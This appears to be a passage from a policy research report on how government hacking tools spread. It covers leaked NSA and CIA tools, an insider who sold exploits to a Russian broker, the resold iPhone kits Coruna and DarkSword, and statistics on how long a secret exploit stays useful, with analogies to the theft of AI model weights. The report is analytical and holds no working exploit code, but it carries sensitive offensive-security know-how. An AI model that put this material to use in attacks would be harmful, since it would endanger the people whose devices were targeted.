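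Buckeye delivered the backdoor with its own exploit tool. To take over a machine remotely, the tool had to corrupt the computer's memory and determine how that memory was laid out. To corrupt the memory, Buckeye used the same flaw as two of the NSA's exploits. To determine the layout, it replaced the American method with a zero-day, a flaw that Microsoft did not know about until Symantec reported it in September 2018. By September 2016, Buckeye had improved the tool to work on more versions of Windows.

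Symantec thought it most likely that Buckeye recorded an Equation Group attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tools from the recording. A network exploit reaches its victim as a stream of data, so a target that records its traffic may capture the exploit too. Consistent with this, Buckeye never used the control program that the NSA's operators used to manage these tools, which suggests it had only the part that a victim would see. Its version of DoublePulsar was also newer than the one in the leak. Symantec considered theft from a poorly secured server or a leak by an insider less likely but did not rule them out. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team for EU institutions, recorded that it was unknown how Buckeye got the tools.

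Itkin and Cohen proposed a different route for Jian. APT31 had both versions of EpMe, for older 32-bit and newer 64-bit Windows, and copied them so closely that they concluded the group must have had the actual files. It could have found them on a Chinese computer that the Equation Group had attacked or on a third party's network that both groups had broken into, or it could have stolen them from the Equation Group's own servers. Itkin and Cohen do not say which is most likely. Having both versions fits the theft of a store of tools slightly better than the capture of a single attack, but one operation against several machines could have exposed both.

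APT31 had Jian by October 2014, about two and a half years before the leak, and used it until Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. Lockheed Martin, the American defence contractor, reported the attack to Microsoft, and Itkin and Cohen infer that the target was probably American. If they are right, somebody attacked an American organisation with an exploit that the NSA had built and kept from Microsoft.

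Tools that changed hands quietly went from one strong state to another, consistent with Schneier's second prediction, but when tools were published, states and criminals got them on the same day, as they do with an open-weight release. Distilling a closed AI model is closer to what Buckeye did, since it also means rebuilding a tool from what an outsider can observe and takes skill to do well.

### Vault 7

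The CIA lost its tools to Joshua Schulte, a software developer in its hacking unit, the Center for Cyber Intelligence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, the CIA moved him to another branch in March 2016 after a dispute with a colleague. In April he used his server administrator powers to regain control of a project the agency had removed him from. His managers noticed, warned him and took those powers away from the developers, but he had secretly left an administrator session open. On 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to copy the unit's entire archive of tools from the backups, and then deleted hundreds of log files. By 5 May he had sent the archive to WikiLeaks.

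WikiLeaks began publishing on 7 March 2017, ten and a half months after the theft, and had made 26 releases by November. The CIA learned of the theft from the first release. The agency's internal review, completed that October, became public in 2020. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, explains that the senator got a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department after it had been used as evidence in court.

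TechTarget's *CIA unaware of Vault 7 theft until WikiLeaks dump* quotes the review's main findings. Staff shared administrator passwords, and most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments, so a person who could reach one could reach the others. The agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The system that held the tools did not monitor user activity, and old data stayed available indefinitely. The unit had prepared nothing to limit the damage if its tools became public. The reviewers could not say how much Schulte had taken, and Dark Reading reports their estimate as 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes.

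Prosecutors tried Schulte three times. In March 2020 a jury convicted him of contempt of court and lying to investigators but could not agree on the theft. A second jury convicted him in July 2022 on eight counts connected with the theft and with secrets he had tried to pass on from jail, and a third convicted him in September 2023 of offences involving child sexual abuse images. In February 2024 the judge, Jesse Furman, sentenced him to 40 years, most of it for the leak. Fortune (2024) reports that Furman considered the damage massive but thought its full extent would probably never be known. Prosecutors said the leak had cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars. It also exposed the agency's past work, since Symantec could now connect the CIA's documents with Longhorn's attacks on at least 40 targets in 16 countries.

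Fewer attackers are known to have reused the CIA's tools than the NSA's. One likely reason is that WikiLeaks published mostly documents and said it would hold back usable weapons. However, it released the source code for Hive in November 2017, according to The Hacker News' *CIA's Hive Malware* (2023). Hive was a system for controlling computers that the CIA had already broken into.

On 21 October 2022, a decoy computer run by the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 recorded an attack that installed a program adapted from the CIA's leaked Hive code. 360 Netlab's *Heads up! Xdr33, A Variant Of CIA’s HIVE Attack Kit Emerges* lists the changes, which included new commands. The attackers had forged a certificate from a template in the leaked code to make the traffic look like Kaspersky's. The firm's researchers doubted that the CIA was behind the adapted program because the changes were not very sophisticated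 and the attackers had got in through a flaw that the affected product's maker already knew about.

The code was still worth adapting nearly five years after its release. Hive does not rely on a vulnerability, so no patch makes it useless. The attackers who adapted it needed only a new way into their targets, and a known flaw was enough. A leaked backdoor or control system can therefore stay useful much longer than a leaked exploit, which makes it more like a file of model weights.

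### Leaks that nobody has found

These are only the cases that somebody discovered, often by luck. The CIA's reviewers wrote that if a rival state had taken the tools and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". They thought a theft of most data on the agency's operational systems might also go unnoticed. Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News it was surprising that Buckeye had used its copies for two years without anyone noticing. A related exploit to EpMe, also in the Shadow Brokers' leak, was on a public website for four years before Itkin and Cohen described it.

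The methods also work better on thieves who copy carelessly. Itkin and Cohen could trace Jian because APT31 had copied pointless details and made mistakes. Programmers who understood the exploit well enough to rewrite it would have left much less evidence, and the result might have passed for an independent discovery. Security firms see mainly what happens on their own customers' machines and decoys, so a first sighting gives only the latest possible date for a tool's first reuse. The program based on Hive had version number 34, while the leaked code had 29, so its owners may have revised it several times before Qihoo 360 caught it.

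The record omits cases of this sort, so tools escape more often, and sooner, than it suggests. But it also omits every tool that a state built, used and retired without losing it, because such a tool gives investigators nothing to compare. The known cases show that two of the world's best-funded intelligence agencies lost large parts of their arsenals, and that rivals had some of the tools years before the public did. The NSA and the CIA have not said how many tools they had, so nobody can say what share of state tools escape, or whether an agency with better security than the CIA had in 2016 would lose fewer.

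## Insiders, brokers and spyware vendors: how hacking tools are sold on

Governments build some of their hacking tools and buy others. Each firm that handles a tool on its way to an agency has a copy that it can lose or its staff can steal. The trade is secretive, but since 2025 an American prosecution and two Google investigations have revealed parts of it.

### How the trade works

The trade in hacking tools begins with the people who find a vulnerability and write an exploit for it. Many work for specialist firms such as Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that sells exploits to the United States and its closest allies. L3Harris created Trenchant in 2018 from two Australian companies, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. Azimuth had built the tool that the FBI used in 2016 to unlock the iPhone of the San Bernardino attacker Syed Rizwan Farook, according to Zero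 Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, by the journalist Kim Zetter.

Finders can also sell to an exploit broker. In September 2023, Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg, raised its advertised offer for some phone exploits to between $200,000 and $20 million. It does not report the flaws to the companies whose software contains them, because a patch would stop the exploits from working. It says it sells only to customers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

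Commercial spyware vendors sell something closer to a finished service. An exploit only gives access to the phone. The vendor also supplies the program that copies messages and photos and the servers that collect them, and replaces exploits as they stop working. A government that buys from a vendor therefore gets several items on Smeets's list at once, though it still needs people who know whom to watch. Many vendors need an export licence from their home government.

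A buyer of exploits risks paying for one that a patch makes useless a week later, so brokers pay in instalments. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* uses court records to describe the contracts in the Trenchant case. The broker paid a first sum once it had checked that the code worked, and further sums if it kept working. The seller could also earn money by updating the exploit after a patch. These terms protect the buyer if Apple or Google patches the flaw, but not if the seller gives the same file to someone else.

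Two think tanks have tried to measure the spyware part of this market. In a 2023 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot counted at least 74 governments that had contracted with companies for spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. They classed 44 of the 74 as autocracies. Forensics tools mostly extract data from phones that the police already hold, so not all 74 governments bought tools to break into phones remotely. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024) maps the sellers, linking 49 vendors to their subsidiaries, suppliers, investors and owners, for a total of 435 entities in 42 countries.

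Both teams worked from public material, such as company registers and press reports. Their totals are therefore minimums, and the counts may rise only because journalists have looked harder. Purchases are also a poor measure of use, because a government may buy a tool and rarely use it. The most serious gap for studying the spread of capabilities is that neither dataset tracks a tool after its first sale.

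### The thefts from Trenchant

Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the NSA, from around 2007 to the mid-2010s (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). In 2016 he joined one of the firms that became Trenchant. When he became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024, he had been stealing from it for two and a half years.

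Williams had "super user" access to the company's secure network, so he could see all its data and the logs of everyone's activity. The network had no connection to the internet, which kept outside hackers away but did not stop him from copying code onto a portable drive in both Washington and Sydney. Schulte had also used an administrator's privileges to take the CIA's archive. Both men had access to the tools they stole and to the records that might have exposed them.

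Williams contacted Operation Zero in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell his first exploit for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. In December 2023 he signed a $2 million contract for another, a price in line with the broker's public offer. One contract included at least three months of technical support at $10,000 a month. By June 2025 he had sold eight components, which Trenchant had meant to sell only to the American government and selected allies. The contracts were worth more than $4 million in total, but he received about $1.3 million.

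A high salary did not keep Williams honest. Prosecutors calculated that Trenchant had paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period, including more than $775,000 in 2024. His lawyer and family blamed depression, burnout and money worries, while prosecutors pointed to his spending on holidays, watches and a $300,000 deposit on a house.

The company was slow to find out. The first sign came in October 2024, when the FBI warned Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant opened an inquiry and put Williams in charge of the person running it. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected a device to the internet. Trenchant later dismissed a developer it suspected of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. He denied it and told TechCrunch that he had worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to any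 for Chrome.

Williams kept selling. In June 2025 he signed a $500,000 contract and sent the code days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. In July he told them that an insider had probably carried the code out on a drive, which was how he had stolen it. On 6 August the agents confronted him with his contracts and payment records, and he confessed.

He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* put the company's loss at more than $35 million. On 24 February 2026 Judge AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison; prosecutors had asked for nine years. She also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, his house and his luxury goods, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

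The $35 million figure is somewhat suspect because it matches an estimate that Williams gave the FBI, before he confessed, of what two of the eight tools were worth. L3Harris and Trenchant gave the court their own account of the damage under seal. In May 2026 the judge ordered him to pay the companies $10 million, Zero Day reported. There is no public estimate of the harm to people whose phones or computers the tools may have been used to hack. Prosecutors said that foreign hackers had "likely used" the exploits on numerous victims, but did not identify any.

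Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were unclassified commercial products, and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that they would reach the Russian government. Common sense makes the second point hard to accept, since the broker advertised that government as a customer, but the point does help explain why prosecutors charged him with stealing his employer's property.

### What the broker did with the tools

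On the day of the sentence, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and companies. According to the Treasury's announcement, which digicat reposted as *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale*, Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. The Treasury did not identify the customer.

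Williams had already seen a sign of resale while he was still dealing with Operation Zero, when he discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold. He could not have stopped it, and he sold at least one more tool afterwards. It is unclear whether the South Korean firm was the unauthorised user the Treasury meant or another party to the resale.

The sanctions list also links this business to organised crime, though the evidence it offers is limited. One of the people on it, Oleg Kucherov, is a suspected member of Trickbot, a gang whose ransomware has hit American hospitals. The Treasury said that Kucherov had worked with Operation Zero in the past, but The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools* points out that it did not explain the connection. The Treasury also did not say that Trickbot had received Trenchant's code, and it described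 the use of the broker's tools for ransomware only as a possibility.

American sanctions freeze assets in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with the people on the list. The State Department acted at the same time under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, using that law for the first time. A company of Zelenyuk's in Dubai dates from December 2024, according to *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), a notice from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs sanctions. The State Department judged in *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) that he had founded it partly to get round sanctions on Russian bank accounts. Another man on the list, Azizjon Mamashoyev, had started his own brokerage in 2025, with operations in the Emirates and Uzbekistan.

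The authorities caught the seller, who lived and owned a house in Washington, and made business harder for the buyer, but they could not get the files back. This fits the third prediction, that legal controls slow the spread of tools without stopping it, though we can't tell from this case how much they slowed it. Fear of prison may well have kept other employees of such firms from selling tools, but court records would not include them.

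AI companies have insiders too, but the contracts suggest that selling a stolen model would differ from selling a stolen exploit. Operation Zero needed Williams after the sale, because only someone who understood the code could repair it when a patch broke it. The continuing payments and messages left more evidence for the FBI to find. A buyer of stolen model weights would need much less help, because no patch can disable them, so the thief could take a single payment and cut contact.

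### Coruna

In February 2025, Google's security researchers caught parts of an iPhone attack that a surveillance company's customer was carrying out with an exploit kit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), which names neither the customer nor the company, reports that two more users were using the same kit before the end of the year.

That summer they found it on many Ukrainian websites, including those of local shops and sellers of industrial equipment. The attackers had broken into these sites to target their visitors, a method called a watering hole attack, but attacked only selected iPhone users in one region. Google attributes this campaign to UNC6353, its label for a suspected Russian espionage group.

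At the end of the year the kit appeared on a very large set of fake Chinese websites, most of them about finance. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to come back on an iPhone. The operators, a profit-seeking group based in China that Google calls UNC6691, attacked iPhone users in any location. On one site they mistakenly installed a developer version that still contained the exploits' internal names, and from this Google learned that the kit was probably called Coruna. The full collection held 23 exploits in five complete chains, covering iPhone software from iOS 13.0 (September 2019) to iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023).

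The kit went from a vendor's customer to a suspected state group and then to criminals in about ten months, in the order Schneier predicted. But Google's dates show only when its researchers first noticed each user. The Chinese group might have had the kit for a year before it set up enough websites to attract attention, and an undetected user might have had it before any of the three.

How the kit passed from one user to the next is also unknown. Google's researchers say only that the pattern suggests an active market in second-hand zero-day exploits. "Zero-day" fits less well than "second-hand", because the first exploit they recovered used a flaw that Apple had patched on 22 January 2024, about 13 months before they saw the attack. By the time the Chinese group was using it, the newest version of iOS that the kit targeted was two years old. Updated iPhones were safe from it, and the kit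 did not proceed on phones in Lockdown Mode, Apple's setting for people at high risk.

An exploit that no longer works on up-to-date phones can still suit criminals well. An intelligence service usually wants one particular person's phone, which may be up to date, but a thief who wants cryptocurrency can put up hundreds of web pages and rob anyone who visits on an outdated phone. Secrecy probably matters too. The owner of a true zero-day has to use it sparingly, because every extra victim raises the chance that Apple will hear of it. Once Apple has issued a patch, there is much less to protect, so a seller can offer the exploit widely and buyers can use it on anyone. If that is right, a patch protects the people who install it but also makes it cheaper to attack those who don't.

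Coruna also shows how the work was divided between the kit's builders and a later user. The exploits came with extensive documentation in fluent English. The program that ran after a successful attack searched the victim's notes for banking terms and had modules for stealing from 18 apps, nearly all of them cryptocurrency wallets. Its messages were in Chinese, and Google's researchers thought a language model might have written some of its comments. The criminals appear to have obtained the exploits, which take rare skill to write, ready-made, and to have written the easier theft program themselves, perhaps with help from AI. A model as capable as Mythos Preview could supply some of the exploits as well.

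### Who built Coruna

The evidence points to an American contractor but does not prove it. Rocky Cole of the mobile security firm iVerify thought the kit had cost millions of dollars and resembled modules that others had publicly linked to the US government. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* quotes his view that it was "very likely" a set of American government tools. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports only that Coruna may have begun as an American capability.

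Two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools told the news site TechCrunch, on condition of anonymity, that Trenchant had developed Coruna, at least in part. Their account is stronger evidence than Cole's because they had worked near the product and did not have to infer its origin from its style, but nobody outside TechCrunch can check it. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, therefore wrote that L3Harris had "likely" designed the tools. Schneier's blog treated the American origin as definite.

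A third clue is that two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that were also exploited as zero-days in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that Kaspersky discovered in 2023. This clue is weaker because, as with Jian, a shared flaw proves little by itself.

This may be connected to the Williams case, though the public evidence doesn't establish a link. The dates fit, since Williams sold Trenchant's code to a Russian broker between 2022 and 2025, and in the summer of 2025 a suspected Russian group was using a kit that Trenchant had probably helped to build. But prosecutors have referred to the stolen tools only as Items 1 to 8, without saying what kind of device they attack, and the court sealed the statements that describe them. Nobody has published a line-by-line comparison like the one that tied Jian to the NSA's exploit.

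The exploit counts don't show whether Williams was Coruna's source either. Williams sold eight components and Coruna has 23 exploits, but Trenchant sold its products both whole and in parts, so one component could have contained several exploits. The first user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer, which would mean that Operation Zero or a later seller also supplied a vendor, or that the kit left Trenchant by another route. Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* notes that the route remains unclear. Williams is a plausible source, but not a confirmed one. According to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*, the criminal case does not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing.

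### DarkSword

DarkSword, a second iPhone exploit chain, suggests that expensive tools can reach other hands while they are still valuable, although Coruna alone could be read as showing that they spread only when nearly worthless. DarkSword used six vulnerabilities, several of them zero-days, against iOS 18.4 to 18.7, which was recent software in late 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces it to several separate users from November 2025 onwards.

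The earliest use of DarkSword that Google saw targeted people in Saudi Arabia through a website posing as Snapchat. Later that month, its researchers saw DarkSword in Turkey in activity they linked to PARS Defense, a Turkish spyware vendor, and in January 2026 they saw a different PARS Defense customer use it in Malaysia. UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, was using DarkSword on Ukrainian websites by December 2025 at the latest. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025. Apple fixed most of them before iOS 26.3, which fixed the rest.

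The users shared the exploits but installed different spyware afterwards, and they differed in skill. The group behind the Saudi attacks made errors in the code that selects an exploit, so some phones received the wrong one. PARS Defense's version selected correctly, and the company did more to hide its work. UNC6353's version also selected correctly but did not cover iOS 18.7, although the group was active later than the others. Google's researchers noticed that one update in the Saudi campaign did not account for iOS 18.7, which Apple had released two months earlier, and inferred that somebody had written the update months before the group obtained or used it.

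These differences suggest that the users received different versions of the same product from one or more suppliers and adapted it themselves, with varying success. This is an inference, because Google has not identified a supplier. Independent discovery is a weaker explanation, since separate teams would be unlikely to find the same six flaws and write nearly the same loading code. Google expects that other vendors or groups also have DarkSword.

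The Saudi campaign gives adoption-capacity theory some support, because the group behind it had the same exploits as PARS Defense but used them less skillfully. The tool was still dangerous, since some phones received an exploit that matched their device.

UNC6353's change of tools fits less well with Smeets's argument that transitory weapons favour states with large programmes. Coruna did not work on iPhones that had kept up with Apple's updates since January 2024. Within about six months of Google first seeing the group with Coruna, it had DarkSword, which worked on software released in 2025. However the group obtained the two tools, nothing suggests that it built either. The market can replace an ageing tool for a customer who could not do so alone, if the customer has the right contacts and enough money.

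## Measurements of how long an offensive advantage lasts

The suspected Russian group that used Coruna replaced it with DarkSword within months. How often an exploit must be replaced depends on how long the underlying flaw stays secret and how fast others act once it is public. Researchers have measured both, though the best data on secrecy end in 2016, long before AI models began to find flaws in large numbers.

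### The lifetime of a secret exploit

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, uses records that outsiders almost never get, from a private group that finds zero-days and builds exploits for them. The records of the group, which the study calls BUSBY, cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart think the collection resembles what a sophisticated state might hold.

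They checked whether the flaws behind these exploits had become public. By March 2016, outsiders had disclosed the flaws behind 75 of the exploits, nearly always in connection with a security patch, and BUSBY had disclosed another eight. The flaws behind 79 exploits were still unknown to the public, and 13 of those were in products whose makers had stopped issuing updates, so they will never be patched. In 21 cases programmers had removed the flaw while rewriting the code, apparently without noticing it. The status of the remaining 24 was uncertain.

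Ablon and Bogart estimated lifetimes from the 127 exploits that had a known date of discovery and were clearly either still secret or made public by outsiders. Because many were still secret when the study ended, they used survival analysis, which treats an exploit still secret after four years as having lasted at least four. Averaging only the exploits that had become public would have given too low a figure. Half of the exploits lost their secrecy within 5.07 years. A quarter lost it within about a year and a half, and another quarter kept it for more than nine and a half years.

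The study's best-known figure, an average life of 6.9 years, is less reliable than the median. The records stopped before the longest-lived exploits had become public, so Ablon and Bogart had to extend the curve by assuming a constant yearly risk of discovery. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 5.4 to 8.8 years.

These figures measure the time until a flaw became public, which can be longer than the time BUSBY alone knew of it. Buckeye used its copies of the NSA's tools for about a year before the public knew of them, and a study like this would have counted the tools as secret for that whole year. The figures also don't measure how long a tool stays useful. Coruna was still useful after Apple had patched the flaws it exploited.

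Ablon and Bogart found no feature of an exploit that reliably predicted a long life. They compared types of flaw, platforms, types of exploit, and software with public and private source code, but the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. Of the nine exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders, seven became public, after an average of only about 1.4 years. Nine is too few to prove anything, but one possible explanation is that sellers can sell the same exploit to more than one buyer. One research team told Ablon and Bogart that brokers had resold its exploits to several parties.

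### Two estimates of rediscovery

Ablon and Bogart also estimated the collision rate, the share of a stockpile that outsiders find and publish in a given period. They modeled an owner who checks the stockpile at regular intervals and discards whatever has become public. The median share discarded per check was 5.76% with yearly checks and 0.87% with checks every 90 days. Over the whole 14 years, the share was about 40%. A collision rate is therefore hard to interpret without the period it covers.

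*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used reports sent to software makers to count the serious flaws in four products that at least two separate parties had reported. It found 340 among 2,679 flaws, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library, but that sample had just 57 flaws and its records were poor.

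The first version of the paper had a higher figure, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported as 15% to 20% within a year. Soon after publication, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. According to the revised paper, Google's database had labelled some Chrome reports as duplicates when Google's own testing software had generated both, or when one person had reported the same flaw twice. After Herr and colleagues checked the records by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

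Even the revised figure is about twice RAND's, mainly because the two studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two people report the same flaw, while Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public finds a flaw that a skilled team has already chosen for use in an operation. Such a team has reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, and it may search differently from people who report flaws for a reward. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, are consistent with this. Researchers duplicated 16.9% of its most serious flaws but 28.1% of those one level down.

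The software differed too. About 60% of RAND's exploits attacked products with private source code, while Herr and colleagues used only products with public source code. Their method also misses some rediscoveries, because criminals do not report flaws and other people have little reason to report one after the maker has patched it. Duplicates therefore show up only between the first report and the patch.

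Neither study measured how often a rival finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which is what worries a government most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's figures. Herr and colleagues did a small check using the Shadow Brokers' leak. Somebody else had already found and used one of five serious flaws in it, which would be a rate of 20%. They advised scepticism because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock the five represent.

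### What the rates imply for one secret and for many

Suppose that every year others find a share r of the flaws that somebody is keeping secret. A flaw then has a chance of 1 − r of lasting one year, and a chance of (1 − r)^t of lasting t years. The rates above give these results:

| Yearly rate of rediscovery | Secret after 1 year | After 5 years | After 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's collision rate) | 94% | 75% | 67% |
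| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, all products) | 87% | 51% | 39% |
| 15% (low end of their first version) | 85% | 44% | 33% |
| 21.9% (Android only) | 78% | 29% | 18% |

The top row's rate of 5.76% a year does not match RAND's own estimate of exploit lifetimes. At that rate, about three-quarters of the exploits should still have been secret after five years, but only half were. One reason is that 5.76% is the median across years, so it can stay the same even if many exploits become public in a few of those years. The yearly figure also seems to count exploits of uncertain status as part of the stockpile, while the lifetime estimate leaves them out.

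The average life of 6.9 years gives a better rate. If the risk is constant, the yearly chance that a flaw stops being secret is 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5%. That is close to the 12.7% Herr and colleagues found, so the studies may disagree less than they appear to. The match could be partly luck, because the risk in their study was far from constant. About two-thirds of the duplicate reports for Chrome arrived within a month of the first report. People probably rediscover the easy flaws quickly, leaving the harder ones, so a rate from the first few months may overstate the risk in later years.

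An owner of many exploits is almost certain to lose some of them. If others find each exploit at a rate of 5.7% a year, an owner of 50 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.943^50) of losing at least one within the year, and would lose about three on average.

Theft can also end a tool's exclusivity. Nobody knows the real rate, but suppose, for illustration, that each tool has a 1% chance of being stolen each year. The chance that a single tool stays exclusive for 6.9 years would fall only from 67% to 62%. But an agency with 100 tools would have a 63% chance of having at least one stolen in any year, and would almost certainly lose one within five years.

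That calculation assumes that thieves take tools one at a time, but Schulte copied the CIA unit's whole archive in one evening. If one theft can take everything, a larger stockpile makes each theft much worse but no more likely. The chance of at least one theft rises with the number of separate places that hold equivalent tools. This version suits AI better, because a developer has a few leading models rather than hundreds of tools. If five developers had comparable models and each ran a 5% risk of theft a year (again an invented figure), the chance that at least one lost its model would be 23% in one year and 54% over three years.

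### From patch to attack

Once a flaw is public, the relevant measure is how long others take to use it. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes an average "time to exploit", the number of days from a patch's release to the start of attacks. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this average was 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before a patch was available.

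Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before the patch comes out. That conclusion is fair, but the average time from patch to first attack does not necessarily reflect the typical case, because a few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can pull it below zero. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined the security firm VulnCheck's list of flaws that attackers have used. Of the flaws added in the first half of 2026, 23% had been attacked on or before the day they were published, down from 29% in 2025. The median time from publication to the first known attack was 80 days, down from 120.

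Both firms found that attackers are getting faster, but defenders still have some time to respond to most flaws. AI can't explain most of the fall in Mandiant's series, because nearly all of it happened by 2024. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and system failures.

Help Net Security describes how attacks on flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software spread quickly in 2025. At least two groups exploited the flaws before the patches of late July, and at least three more did so afterwards. One profit-seeking group used them to install ransomware. Criminals have also become faster at passing on access to a network they have broken into. The median time before a second group took over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs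 the second group's software during the break-in.

Writing the exploit is also taking less time. BUSBY's developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a fully working exploit, and 71% took a month or less. Mythos Preview needed an hour for its first Firefox exploit, though BUSBY's customers often required an exploit to work on several versions of a product.

### The surge of 2026

Makers and researchers register flaws in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts about 47,800 new entries in 2025 and about 109,300 in 2026 up to 5 December. Monthly entries rose from 4,275 in January 2026 to 17,223 in November. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported that forecasters had raised their forecast for the year by 46%, to roughly 66,000. The count passed that forecast in September.

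Serious flaws account for much of the growth. The list gained about 8,000 flaws rated high or critical in November 2026, up from about 1,250 a year earlier. The makers of the affected products often assign these ratings themselves.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching accounts for "a majority of what we're seeing" (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 of the year's CVE entries by 9 November, about 0.5%. The rest came from many other researchers and firms, some of them using AI tools of their own. The monthly count climbed steeply from the summer onwards, with no jump in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to a few dozen partners. So within months of that announcement, many researchers and firms could use AI to find flaws, at least flaws worth registering.

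The share of these flaws that attackers have used has not grown. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.4% in the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier, and Cornelißen reports that it was still about 1.4% in mid-November. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could trace to AI-assisted discovery. Garrity concluded that the evidence did not yet justify the alarm about AI, and that wider access to advanced models was more likely to help defenders than attackers.

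However, even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same, the number exploited rises as the total grows. If the 1.4% share held for the first 100,000 entries of 2026, about 1,400 flaws would be under attack, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) added to its list in all of 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google put the growth in exploitation at almost 100%.

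Garrity's detailed figures also stop in June, when the monthly count was less than half of November's, and attacks often come months or years after a flaw is published. Roughly 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in the two previous years, which suggests that attackers had not yet sped up as much as discovery had. But the CVE list mostly records what people chose to report, so a flaw that an attacker finds with AI and keeps secret isn't counted until somebody notices the attack.

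The surge in registered flaws threatens owners of secret exploits, because any newly registered flaw may be one they were relying on. If AI doubled the yearly risk of discovery, the average life of an exploit in RAND's model would halve, from 6.9 years to about three and a half. Nobody has measured how much that risk has changed. The number of registered flaws has more than doubled, but many of the new ones may be in software that no intelligence service cares about. Flaws that survived decades of human inspection, like the one Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, are probably the most affected, since people had already found the easy ones.

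### More states, and the same leaders

The number of states with a military cyber force has clearly grown. The political scientist Jason Blessing's dataset of such forces shows far more in 2018 than in 2000, and Smeets's count of publicly established commands is above 40. Both count organisations, including any that have never broken into a network.

Rankings are meant to measure ability instead. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, sorted 15 countries into three tiers. The United States was alone in the first. The second contained Australia, Britain, Canada, China, France, Israel and Russia, and the third contained India, Indonesia, Iran, Japan, Malaysia, North Korea and Vietnam. This suggests that the entry of dozens of new forces had not removed the US lead.

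But a single ranking cannot show whether the lead was shrinking, because a country can stay first while the gap to second place narrows. The IISS also judged much more than hacking, including each country's digital industry, defences and influence abroad, so a state may rank low and still do great harm. North Korea, the alleged source of WannaCry, and Iran are both in the bottom tier.

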